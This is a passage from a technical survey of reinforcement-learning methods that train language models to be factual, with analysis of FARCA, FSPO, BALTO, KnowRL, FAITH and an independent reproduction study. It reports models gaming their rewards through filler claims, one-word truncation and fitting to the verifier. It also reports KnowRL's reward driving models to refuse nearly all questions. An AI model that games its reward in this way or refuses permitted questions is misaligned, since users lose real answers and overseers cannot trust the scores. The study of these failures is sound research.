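The verifier is a small model, HHEM-2.1-Open, that scores from 0 to 1 how well the evidence supports a fact. FARCA rescales this score h to run from −1 to +1, using r = 2h − 1. It then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and runs the verifier again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict depended on relevant evidence and gets a reliability weight w close to 1. If the score barely changes, w is low. The weights are centred on a change of 0.16, the median in a sample of the training data.

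The advantage for the fact's tokens is a blend of the answer's advantage A and the advantage that the verdict alone would give:

$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

The formula reduces to FSPO's rule when w = 1 and r = ±1, and to ordinary GRPO when w = 0. If A is positive, it simplifies to A[1 − w(1 − r)], so even the firmest rejection (r = −1) turns reinforcement into a penalty only if w is above 0.5. The average w during training was 0.512, at which a firm rejection almost exactly cancels the reinforcement. The formula reversed the direction of the training signal for 10.7% of the stretches of text that stated a fact, and changed only its strength for another 39.5%.

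The reliability test should catch some verifier errors and miss others. If the evidence doesn't mention a true fact, the verifier will probably give it a low score with or without the most similar sentence, so the wrong rejection gets little weight. But if a sentence about a different person with the same name misleads the verifier, removing that sentence changes the score a lot, so the wrong acceptance gets a high weight. A correct verdict can also look unreliable when two evidence sentences state the same fact, because removing one barely changes the score.

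### What one wrong verdict does

Suppose an answer with an advantage of +1 contains a false claim in a sentence of its own. For FARCA, assume a signed score of −0.8 if the verifier rejects the claim and +0.8 if it accepts it. In the last row, the verifier wrongly rejects a true claim in the same answer.

| Claim and verdict | GRPO | FSPO | FARCA, w = 0.8 | FARCA, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, rejected (right) | +1 | −1 | −0.44 | +0.46 |
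| False claim, accepted (wrong) | +1 | +1 | +0.84 | +0.94 |
| True claim, rejected (wrong) | +1 | −1 | −0.44 | +0.46 |

For the first cell in the FARCA columns, the calculation is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.44.

If the verifier misses the false claim, both methods reinforce it about as much as ordinary GRPO would. A low reliability weight doesn't help, because it moves the signal back towards the answer's advantage, which is also wrong for this claim. A low weight does help when the verifier wrongly rejects the true claim. At w = 0.3, FARCA still gives that claim a signal of +0.46, whereas FSPO gives it −1. But if a *correct* rejection gets a low weight, the update still reinforces the false claim. FARCA therefore gains from the weights only if they tend to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

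Wrongly accepting a false claim does more damage when the answer has a negative advantage. Ordinary GRPO would discourage the claim along with the rest of the answer, but with an advantage of −1, FSPO gives the claim +1. FARCA gives it +0.44 at w = 0.8 and −0.46 at w = 0.3.

With a precision reward, one wrong verdict in a 20-claim answer changes the reward by 0.05, and all 20 claims share the effect. With FSPO, a wrong verdict reverses the direction of the training update for the sentence containing the misjudged claim, while the error affects other sentences only through the small change in the answer's score. Averaging over a response's claims makes its precision score less noisy, but it does not correct the direction of the update for the misjudged claim.

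The errors can average out only over many training examples. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 20% of true claims about dates of birth, and all pushes are the same size. The push for a single claim is then in the wrong direction 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the net push is wrong about 6% of the time over five such claims and about 2% over nine. Averaging helps the model learn general habits, such as which kinds of detail to state. It helps less with any particular fact, because a verifier usually repeats its mistake when it sees the same claim and evidence again.

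Dense credit also requires more of the verifier than a comparison of precision scores does. With yes-or-no verdicts that set the sign, the average push is

$$(1-2b)\,|A| \;\text{ for a true claim} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -(1-2a)\,|A| \;\text{ for a false one}$$

if verdict errors are unrelated to |A|. Each error rate therefore has to be below 0.5. Suppose that a = 0.05 and b = 0.6 for facts about obscure people. J is 0.35, so a precision reward would still rank equally obscure answers correctly on average. But the sign rule would push true claims about these people *down*, by 0.2|A| on average, and there is no group mean to subtract that would remove the bias. FSPO's neutral verdict reduces this problem when the evidence is merely missing. FARCA's signed score has no separate category for missing evidence, so it relies on the reliability weight.

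The size of the push still depends on the answer's overall score. In the example group, FSPO reinforces a true claim in C, the least accurate answer, by 1.21, but a true claim in A by only 0.40. The two claims deserve the same credit, and they get different amounts only because C's score is further from the group's average. Noise in the overall score therefore also changes the size of the push. In the earlier group of four equally accurate answers, the advantages came from verifier errors alone. Under FSPO, this noise could no longer reverse the push on a claim with a definite verdict, but it would make some pushes three times as strong as others.

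Li and Ng's rule multiplies every sentence's verdict by |A|, the size of the answer's advantage, so an answer whose reward exactly equals the group's average gets no update, however many errors it contains. This contradicts their argument that checking sentences guarantees a learning signal even when the final result is wrong. Exact ties with the average are uncommon only because the answer's reward also includes the sentence scores.

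### FARCA's results

FARCA's tests used two 3-billion-parameter models and the same data mix as FSPO: 2,000 questions with supplied evidence and 8,523 mathematics problems. The strongest competing method was FaithRL, from *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* (2026), which penalises unsupported reasoning steps while preserving valid partial derivations. The averages in the table cover SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, and the three truthfulness tests used for FSPO.

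| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, average | Llama-3.2-3B, average | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.94 | 13.45 | 32.20 |
| GRPO, mathematics only | 9.67 | 7.43 | 54.80 |
| GRPO, full data | 23.21 | 18.03 | 53.22 |
| FSPO | 20.04 | 16.18 | 36.20 |
| FaithRL | 23.61 | 18.36 | 53.80 |
| FARCA | 25.36 | 20.57 | 63.20 |

Ordinary GRPO on mathematics alone roughly halved the Qwen model's average, which supports Li and Ng's warning about training only on final results. But FSPO did worse than ordinary GRPO on the full data with both models, the opposite of what Li and Ng found. One possible reason is that a single verdict per sentence gives the wrong signal when the sentence contains both true and false facts. The models were also less than half the size of Li and Ng's, and FSPO's settings may have suited them less well.

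Removing parts of FARCA lowered the Qwen model's average in each case:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 25.36 |
| One averaged signal for the whole sentence | 24.40 |
| Every verdict treated as fully reliable | 24.43 |
| Score rounded to −1, 0 or +1 | 24.89 |

Mapping facts to their own words and weighting the verdicts thus each added about one point. Three runs with different settings for how sharply the reliability weight reacts scored 25.31, 25.36 and 25.47, so the one-point differences are probably not chance variation between runs. They are still small, since on HalluQA the loss from applying the signal to whole sentences is about eight answers out of 450.

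The mathematics results raise doubts about how much of FARCA's lead comes from better factual credit. FARCA scored 63.2 on MATH-500, about ten points more than ordinary GRPO, even though it used ordinary GRPO for the mathematics problems and its fact extractor skips mathematical derivations. Its three reduced versions scored between 61.0 and 62.8, also well above every competing method. Better factual reasoning might carry over to mathematics, but another difference in the training set-up could explain the gap and could also have raised the truthfulness scores. All three reduced versions also beat FaithRL's average of 23.61.

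The tests also provide little evidence about long answers. They require short answers or a choice between two candidates, and FARCA's average obscures a SimpleQA score of only 3.56 out of 100. During training, every factual question came with passages containing the relevant evidence. For an open-ended biography, the verifier would have to find its own evidence, and more of its rejections would probably be of true claims whose evidence the search had missed. The reliability weight might reduce the effect of those errors, but it would also weaken the correction of invented details that no page mentions.

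## Balancing penalties and rewards within a response

FSPO and FARCA adjust the signal for each sentence or fact, but the strength of that signal still depends on how the whole answer scored against its group. BALTO (Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization, June 2026) drops the comparison between answers. It computes each token's signal from the verdicts within one answer and makes the penalties and rewards in that answer add up to zero. It is meant for answers that must stay faithful to supplied documents, so a claim counts as hallucinated if the documents contradict it or don't contain it.

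A pilot study in *BALTO* shows why a single score per answer works poorly for this task. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered questions from FinLLM-Eval, a financial benchmark full of numbers, eight times each. Hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of an answer on average, with a median of 1.87%, but 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one hallucinated answer. In a 500-token answer, 2.77% is about 14 tokens, and a yes-or-no reward that fails the answer because of them also penalizes the other 486.

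### The rule

The verifier is a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that extracts the claims, compares them with the documents, and copies the shortest stretch of text that makes each false claim wrong, all in one call. If an answer states that total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024 and only the figure is wrong, the penalty applies to "11.4%" and the rest of the claim counts as neutral. If the verifier can't isolate the error, the whole claim gets the penalty. Asking for these stretches adds only about 1% to the time of a training step.

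Let N⁻ be the number of wrong tokens in an answer and N⁺ the number of tokens in its faithful claims. The advantage of token t is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } t \text{ is a wrong token} \\ +N^-/N^+ & \text{if } t \text{ belongs to a faithful claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer without errors has N⁻ = 0, so all its advantages are zero and it produces no update. If an answer has errors but no faithful claims, only the penalty applies.

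In a 100-token answer with 5 wrong tokens, 50 faithful ones and 45 neutral ones, BALTO gives each wrong token −1 and each faithful token 5/50 = +0.1. The penalties total −5 and the bonuses +5. If the model adds 50 tokens of safe filler, the bonus falls to 0.05 per faithful token, so the bonuses still total +5. With a fixed bonus of 0.3 per faithful token, the same filler would raise the total from 15 to 30. Under BALTO, padding cannot increase the total bonus, and in an answer without errors it earns nothing.

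Two weaker incentives to add filler remain. Every filler token in a flawed answer still gets a small positive signal. The training objective also divides each answer's signal by N⁻ + N⁺, so in the example each wrong token gets −1/55 (−0.018) without the added filler and −1/105 (−0.0095) with it. The filler roughly halves the correction of the error. Standard GRPO's division by length has a similar effect.

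The size of a claim's bonus has little to do with the claim's merit. In the example, a true claim gets +0.1 per token, but it would get +0.5 per token if the same answer had 25 wrong tokens, and nothing if the answer had none.

Balancing within an answer also loses the information that comparing answers provides. Suppose one of eight error-free answers covers everything the reader asked for and the other seven give a single figure each. All eight get zero, so the model learns nothing from the complete one. A missing fact has no tokens to reward, and no other term in the rule favours completeness.

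Penalizing a false claim doesn't supply the right fact. This may not matter much for a wrong figure, because the right one is usually in the documents and can gain the probability that the wrong one loses. An invented event has no correct replacement, so the model should not have begun the sentence, and a penalty on a few words in the middle has little effect on whether the model starts such a sentence.

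### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem in *BALTO* concerns the variance of the training gradient, which is the sum of each token's own gradient multiplied by its advantage. Let σ² be the variance of one token's gradient and T, in this section only, the number of *tokens* in the answer. GRPO gives all T tokens the same advantage, so the variance of the sum is at least Tσ², provided the correlations between token gradients are not negative on average. Under BALTO, the absolute values of the advantages add up to at most 2N⁻. Even in the worst case, where all the gradients reinforce each other, the variance is therefore at most (2N⁻)²σ². It follows that BALTO has the lower variance whenever

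$$4\,E[(N^-)^2] < T$$

At the pilot's average of 2.77% wrong tokens, the condition becomes 4 × 0.0277² × T² < T, which holds only for answers shorter than about 325 tokens. Variation in N⁻ between answers lowers this limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It just fails in the 100-token example, where 4 × 5² is exactly 100, but if the token gradients are uncorrelated, BALTO's variance there is 5 × 1² + 50 × 0.1² = 5.5 in units of σ², compared with an average of 100 for GRPO.

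Lower variance does not by itself make training better. Dividing every GRPO advantage by ten would cut the variance a hundredfold but leave the signal just as noisy relative to its size. On RAGTruth, a collection of document-based tasks, BALTO's gradients had an average norm of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the response-level methods, but much of that gap may reflect smaller advantages on fewer tokens. The theorem also leaves out clipping and the division by length. In the example, GRPO divides by all 100 tokens and BALTO by only 55, which reduces the ratio of GRPO's variance to BALTO's from 18 to 5.5.

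The second theorem compares BALTO with a yes-or-no reward as the probability p of an error-free answer changes. With the yes-or-no reward, the expected GRPO gradient is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it approaches zero when almost every answer contains an error. The advantage of an answer with an error is −√(p/(1 − p)), which grows in magnitude without limit as p approaches 1. BALTO's expected gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so it is large early in training and shrinks as errors become rare.

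The yes-or-no reward is weak early in training, but the share of faithful claims still separates better answers from worse ones when none is perfect. In practice, the penalty for a failing answer cannot grow without limit, because GRPO compares each answer only with its own group. If one answer in a group of eight fails, its advantage is −2.65, however reliable the model has become.

BALTO's advantages can exceed +1 when wrong tokens outnumber faithful ones, although the theorem also states that they always lie between −1 and +1. With 30 wrong tokens and 10 faithful ones, each faithful token gets +3. Such answers are rare when the model is given documents, but not when it writes from memory. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' tests, biographies written by the untrained Qwen3-8B averaged about 21 incorrect claims and 9 correct ones, which would give each faithful token roughly +2.4 if tokens were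 distributed in the same proportion. Capping the advantages at +1 would restore the bound, but they would then no longer sum to zero.

### Four rewards under one verifier

*BALTO* compares four ways of using the same verifier: a yes-or-no reward for the whole answer, the share of faithful claims, a version of FSPO that flips signs claim by claim, and the balanced rule. In ConFiQA, one of the three datasets, the documents conflict with well-known facts by design.

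In the table, the first number is *faithfulness*, the percentage of answers with no hallucinated claim. The second is *informativeness*, the percentage of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same prompt. The paper reports identical FSPO results for both model sizes, probably a copying mistake, so the table includes them only for the larger model.

| Model and training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
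|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 68.2 / 100 | 40.4 / 100 | 34.6 / 100 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| Share of faithful claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 80.3 / 100 | 62.2 / 100 | 57.1 / 100 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 97.8 / 96.3 | 89.8 / 21.3 | 82.0 / 23.3 |
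| Share of faithful claims | 88.0 / 92.8 | 93.1 / 50.9 | 78.2 / 43.6 |
| BALTO | 99.0 / 96.2 | 94.0 / 56.7 | 88.7 / 42.1 |

BALTO has the highest faithfulness in every column. Its lead over rewarding the share of faithful claims is wide in some cases and less than a point in others, such as FinLLM-Eval with the larger model. BALTO also led on faithfulness with a Llama-3.1-8B model, scoring 96.7% on RAGTruth and 76.3% on FinLLM-Eval.

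The first two rewards use the same verifier, so comparing them provides the clean test that was missing when Binary RAR was compared with a VeriScore reward. On RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, rewarding the share of faithful claims preserved more informativeness than the yes-or-no reward with both Qwen models, by 12 to 30 points, and gave higher faithfulness in three of the four cases. The yes-or-no reward had done better in Chen, Asai and colleagues' tests, but the verifier here also rejects claims the documents don't mention, which makes long answers more likely to fail. The GRPO objective in *BALTO* also lacks the KL penalty that probably protected correct claims under Binary RAR.

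A graded reward also beat a yes-or-no one in a test on financial questions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that falls exponentially with the number of errors, up to a cap. With Qwen3-8B, this reward led to higher faithfulness than a reward of 1 for an error-free answer and 0 otherwise, and training settled sooner. Like an all-or-nothing reward, the graded reward gives no credit for true filler but favours cutting responses short.

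Yin and colleagues therefore added a second reward, which BALTO lacks. It is 1 if the answer has at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer and 0 otherwise. Without it, answers on their two datasets lost between 1.1 and 1.5 claims on average, out of roughly 8 to 13, and faithfulness didn't improve. Unsupported claims count towards the threshold too, but the threshold adjusts to each prompt, and claims beyond it don't increase the reward.

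Every method lost informativeness on FinLLM-Eval, and the smaller model lost more than the larger one under the three rewards with usable results.

These figures probably exaggerate the loss. The untrained model scores 100 because its own answers are the reference. If it answered each prompt a second time and ties were rare, the new answer would have at least as many claims as the old one only slightly more than half the time. BALTO's 57.9% with the larger model could therefore mean almost no change in the typical number of claims, whereas 23.3% for the smaller model under the yes-or-no reward points to a real reduction. The measure also counts false claims, so an answer that drops one false claim and keeps everything else can be scored as a loss. Average numbers of claims, which Yin and colleagues report, would be easier to interpret.

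The same problem affects the Q-Score, the product of faithfulness and informativeness that *BALTO* uses as its overall measure. On FinLLM-Eval, BALTO raises the larger model's Q-Score from 34.6 to 53.6 but lowers the smaller model's from 57.1 to 37.3. On both RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model has a higher Q-Score than any of its trained versions in the table. The untrained model automatically gets the maximum informativeness score, so the Q-Score is more useful for comparing trained models with each other.

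In pairwise comparisons, another language model acting as judge mostly favoured BALTO. The one clear exception was FinLLM-Eval with the smaller model, where 57.7% of the judgements favoured answers from the model trained on the share of faithful claims.

The same verifier supplied the training signal and measured faithfulness, so a model that learned which errors the verifier misses would look more faithful than it is. BALTO's 8-billion-parameter model scored 98.4% on RAGTruth, above Claude Opus 4.8 at 96.3%, and some of that may be adaptation to the verifier. A test on MT-RAG, a set of multi-turn conversations about documents, avoids this problem by measuring word overlap with reference answers. BALTO raised precision from 35.0% to 40.8% and recall from 44.7% to 47.4%, while using the share of faithful claims as the reward raised precision to 39.2% and left recall almost unchanged. So at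 least part of BALTO's gain doesn't depend on its verifier, and on this dataset the model did not become more precise by leaving content out.

### Changing the bonus

Three variants of BALTO show what the bonus contributes. One gives faithful tokens no bonus, and the others give each a fixed bonus of 0.3 or 1. The results are for the 8-billion-parameter model, again with faithfulness first and informativeness second:

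| Bonus per faithful token | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| N⁻/N⁺ (BALTO) | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| 0 | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
| 0.3 | 84.0 / 93.2 | 56.0 / 81.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 |
| 1 | 76.3 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |

With penalties alone, the model became less faithful and less informative. The drop in informativeness is expected because nothing offsets the pressure against stating facts. The drop in faithfulness is more surprising, and may mean that lowering the probability of a wrong token without raising that of the supported text around it often leads to another error.

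The fixed bonuses have the opposite problem. In the example with 5 wrong and 50 faithful tokens, the balanced bonus is 0.1, so the bonuses outweigh the penalties three to one when set at 0.3 and ten to one when set at 1. On RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, both fixed bonuses led to more claims than BALTO and far more answers with errors. At 0.3, faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval was only six points above the untrained model's. Fixed rewards for each statement can be expected to encourage this padding, although Wen and colleagues' RLFH, which uses them with other safeguards, did not show it.

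A larger fixed bonus did not always do more harm. Faithfulness on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval was higher with a bonus of 1 than with 0.3, and simply adding up penalties and bonuses doesn't explain why. With only one result per setting, the difference could be due to chance. A smaller fixed bonus, close to the typical value of N⁻/N⁺, would be a stricter test of whether the exact balance within each answer matters or only the bonus's average size.

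The choice of which tokens to penalise also affects the balance. Suppose the 5 wrong tokens belong to claims with 15 tokens in total. Penalising the whole claims would also put −1 on 10 correct tokens and raise the bonus for the 50 faithful tokens from 0.1 to 0.3. The penalties and bonuses would still sum to zero, but two thirds of the penalty would fall on correct tokens.

### Missed errors and false alarms

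*BALTO* also tests the effect of wrong labels, using the 8-billion-parameter model on FinLLM-Eval. Missing 20% of the wrong tokens lowered the Q-Score from 53.6 to 48.7, the same as FSPO's. Marking 20% of the faithful tokens as wrong lowered it about four times as much, to 33.2, slightly below the untrained model's 34.6.

Equal rates are not equal numbers of mistakes, however. In the answer with 5 wrong and 50 faithful tokens, a 20% rate means one missed token or ten false alarms. If a missed token counts as faithful, the signals change as follows:

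| Labels | Penalised tokens | Bonus | Average push on wrong tokens | Average push on faithful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | +0.10 | −1 | +0.10 |
| 1 wrong token missed | 4 | +0.08 | −0.78 | +0.08 |
| 10 faithful tokens flagged | 15 | +0.375 | −1 | +0.10 |

The false alarms leave the average push on both kinds of token unchanged, because the higher bonus for the other 40 faithful tokens exactly makes up for the ten penalties. More generally, let a and b be the false-support and false-reject rates for tokens, and replace the noisy counts with their expected values. The average pushes are then

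$$+\frac{J N^-}{M} \;\text{ for a faithful token} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{J N^+}{M} \;\text{ for a wrong one}$$

where M = (1 − b)N⁺ + aN⁻ is the expected number of tokens labelled faithful. Both keep the right sign as long as J is positive. FSPO's sign rule is less forgiving, since it needs each error rate to be below 0.5.

If the average reward is right, the damage from random false alarms must come from the noise. A faithful token in the example gets −1 a fifth of the time and +0.375 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.55, more than five times the average of 0.10, so it takes about 30 independent labels to average the noise down to the size of the signal. Missed errors add noise only to the few wrong tokens and weaken the signal by about a fifth. Error-free answers should produce no update, but false alarms make them produce updates that are pure noise.

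The larger number of faithful tokens therefore probably explains much of the difference. Flagging 2% of the faithful tokens in the example would produce one false alarm, matching the one missed error. The standard deviation of the push on a faithful token would then be 0.16 instead of 0.55. Flipping the same *number* of tokens each way would test whether a single false alarm does more harm than a single miss.

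Studies of whole-answer rewards find the reverse. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, conclude that wrongly accepting an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one at the same J. They rely on an experiment by Rad and colleagues in which false acceptances did more damage. BALTO's two noise conditions also have the same J, 0.8. The two findings are compatible if errors do the most harm when they fall on the larger class. Only about 13% of the answers from Rad and colleagues' model were correct at the start, so false acceptances could affect most of what it wrote. In BALTO, most factual tokens are correct, so false alarms can affect more tokens than missed errors can.

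A human check of BALTO's verifier found a precision of 81.3% in flagging hallucinations, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. That is much better than the precision in the condition that caused the drop to 33.2. In the example, flagging 20% of the 50 faithful tokens along with the 5 wrong ones makes only 5 of the 15 flags correct, a precision of 33%. If the 81.3% held for tokens and the verifier caught all 5 wrong ones, it would mistakenly flag only about one faithful token, or 2.3% of the 50. The drop to 33.2 therefore doesn't show how much harm the actual verifier's errors do.

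Other verifiers raise more false alarms. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human labels on RAGTruth. Eight models without special training for the task, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, caught 90% to 99% of the hallucinated answers, but only 45% to 61% of the answers they flagged were hallucinated. A small judge that Yu and colleagues trained for the task caught only 71.6% of the hallucinated answers, but 85.9% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. For a rule like BALTO's, a verifier like the trained judge looks preferable, although these figures are for whole answers and may not carry over to tokens.

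Precision also changes during training even if the verifier's error rates don't. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) makes this point about code verifiers, whose precision depends on how many programs are correct. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. When 65% of answers are hallucinated, as on FinLLM-Eval before training, 97% of its flags are right. When only 7.5% are hallucinated, as after training with BALTO, 59% of its flags are right. BALTO learns only from flagged answers, so false alarms make up a growing share of its updates as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

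The flipped labels in BALTO's test were also random, which is the milder kind of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger can halt its progress or make it collapse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that a lower error rate does not guarantee better training. In one experiment, a checker accepted wrong numbers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Restricting this tolerance to one side lowered the initial rate of false acceptances, but the trained models did worse, apparently because the errors now all pushed them in the same direction. A verifier for financial answers could have a similar bias if it accepted generous rounding in only one direction. BALTO would then give the wrong figures a bonus every time, and balancing within the answer would not correct this.

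## An independent test of five factuality training methods

Developers usually test a factuality method with their own choice of base model, prompts and verifier, which makes published gains hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods and tested each twice, first in a set-up close to the original and then on a common benchmark. *FLAME*, *FactAlign* and the online method of Chen and colleagues (here called FactGRPO) score claims in long answers. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, reward short answers to questions with a known answer.

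### Two rewards built for short answers

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) adds up three scores. The format score is +1 or −1. The answer score is +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The third score is the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. An attempt with probability p of being right has an expected answer score of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so refusing scores higher on average whenever p is below two thirds.

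Ren and colleagues' results fit this incentive. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and the number of correct answers stayed at five.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first samples six answers to each training question. It then assigns the question one of four "knowledge states", based on the share of answers that are correct and how much the answers differ in meaning, and adds that state to the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus of +2, +1, −1 or −2 that depends on the state. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. The bonus is the same for every answer to a given question, so in principle only the point for correctness favours one answer over another.

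### What reproduced in the original set-ups

None of the five methods' results reproduced in full. The table gives one or two main results for each method, in percent or percentage points unless marked as counts.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: lead in biography precision over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME: answers preferred to standard training's | 51.2% | 37.7% |
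| FactAlign, retrained Gemma 2B: change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO: supported claims per biography (count) | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH: precision gained from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

*FLAME* led even though its factuality-based preference training slightly lowered biography precision, from 54.6% to 54.2%. Ordinary preference training lowered it more, from 53.9% to 51.6%. Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes for the unreleased reward models, which may explain part of the drop in helpfulness.

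The released *FactAlign* model did better than the retrained one. On 190 prompts, it made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its base model, and its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher. The retrained model was trained without the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in. Its answers shrank from 705 words to 593, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

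KnowRL's accuracy gain reproduced, but the accuracy measure excludes refusals. The released model refused 93.0% of 500 questions, up from 10.2% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Four of the training runs also ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. A run with the published learning rate and the supervised first stage kept refusals near 0.2%. The reward in that run still favoured refusing, but the supervised stage had made refusals rare among the sampled answers.

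### One base model and one verifier

Amatya and colleagues compared the methods on a common benchmark by using each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They used VeriScore to score the models' biographies and their answers to the fact-seeking instructions of Alpaca-Fact, with K fixed at 20 and 19, respectively. Another language model marked which claims were relevant to the prompt, so the scores could also be computed without the irrelevant claims.

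| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Relevant only: precision | Relevant only: F1@20 | Alpaca-Fact: claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 29.4 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 26.6 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 28.1 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 33.1 | 58.2% |
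| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 25.4 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 0.1 | 10.1% |

Only two improvements were statistically significant. One was FAITH's gain in precision on relevant claims, which came from answers about one word long. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in relevance-filtered F1@20, which was no longer significant when K was raised to 23.

No method significantly improved the share of short questions answered correctly either. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH.

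### Truncation and padding

FAITH is an extreme case of truncation. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model, yet their precision was the highest in the table. That precision figure understates how much brevity can help, because answers with no claims counted as zero. About 65% of all the claims in FAITH's biographies were supported, compared with 43% of the untrained model's. FAITH's biographies would score higher on average under a plain precision reward, but the untrained model's would score higher under Chen and colleagues' smoothed version.

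KnowRL shows padding. Its biographies contained 2.2 more claims than the untrained model's but 0.7 fewer supported ones.

Both changes came mainly from the supervised stage, not reinforcement learning. After the supervised stage alone, FAITH's average biography had already shrunk from 274 words to 3, because the training examples were short reference answers. KnowRL's biographies already had about 31 claims and a precision of 27.0%. Reinforcement learning then moved precision and F1@K by less than three points in every method with a separate supervised stage, and none of these differences was significant. The TruthfulQA losses also appeared in the supervised stage. The benchmark results therefore reflect the supervised examples more than the rewards.

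### How common filler claims are

Each method that answered at length included filler claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies (36% to 46%), while FAITH did so in one. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the long-answer methods' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact.

The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. Asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This reply scored 0.93 on the precision term. Another reply, about Rangi Te Kanawa, switched to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. Both replies came from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake, but that term could have added at most 0.1. A second run with the full reward gave almost the same benchmark results.

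These findings show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training on it led the model to write more filler. FactGRPO's 36% was at the low end of the range. The untrained model averaged about 1.4 filler claims per biography and FactGRPO about 1.1. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model averaged 4.0 and FactGRPO 4.4. With longer training, the model might have exploited the incentive more, as the off-topic answers in Chen and colleagues' early experiments suggest.

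### Scoring every method's answers with every reward

Amatya and colleagues also applied each reward to the other methods' answers. They left out FAITH's answers because its one-word replies distort per-word scores. The table shows how far each set of answers scored above or below the untrained model's.

| Answers from | FLAME reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | FactGRPO reward | FAITH reward |
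|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | −0.09 | −0.25 | +0.050 | 0.000 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.026 | 0.000 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.004 | 0.000 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40 | −2.24 | −0.349 | +1.028 | −3.97 |

FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own. KnowRL's reward gave KnowRL's answers and the untrained model's nearly the same score, and it gave FLAME's a higher one. FactGRPO's large lead under its own reward comes from formatting, because all the other answers lacked the required markers and received −1.

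Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity rather than factuality. The table only partly supports this, because they divided the *FLAME*, *FactAlign* and FAITH rewards by the number of words, which changes what those rewards favour. For example, two equally precise answers of different lengths get the same precision reward, but the shorter one scores higher when the reward is calculated per thousand words.

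### How stable the measurements are

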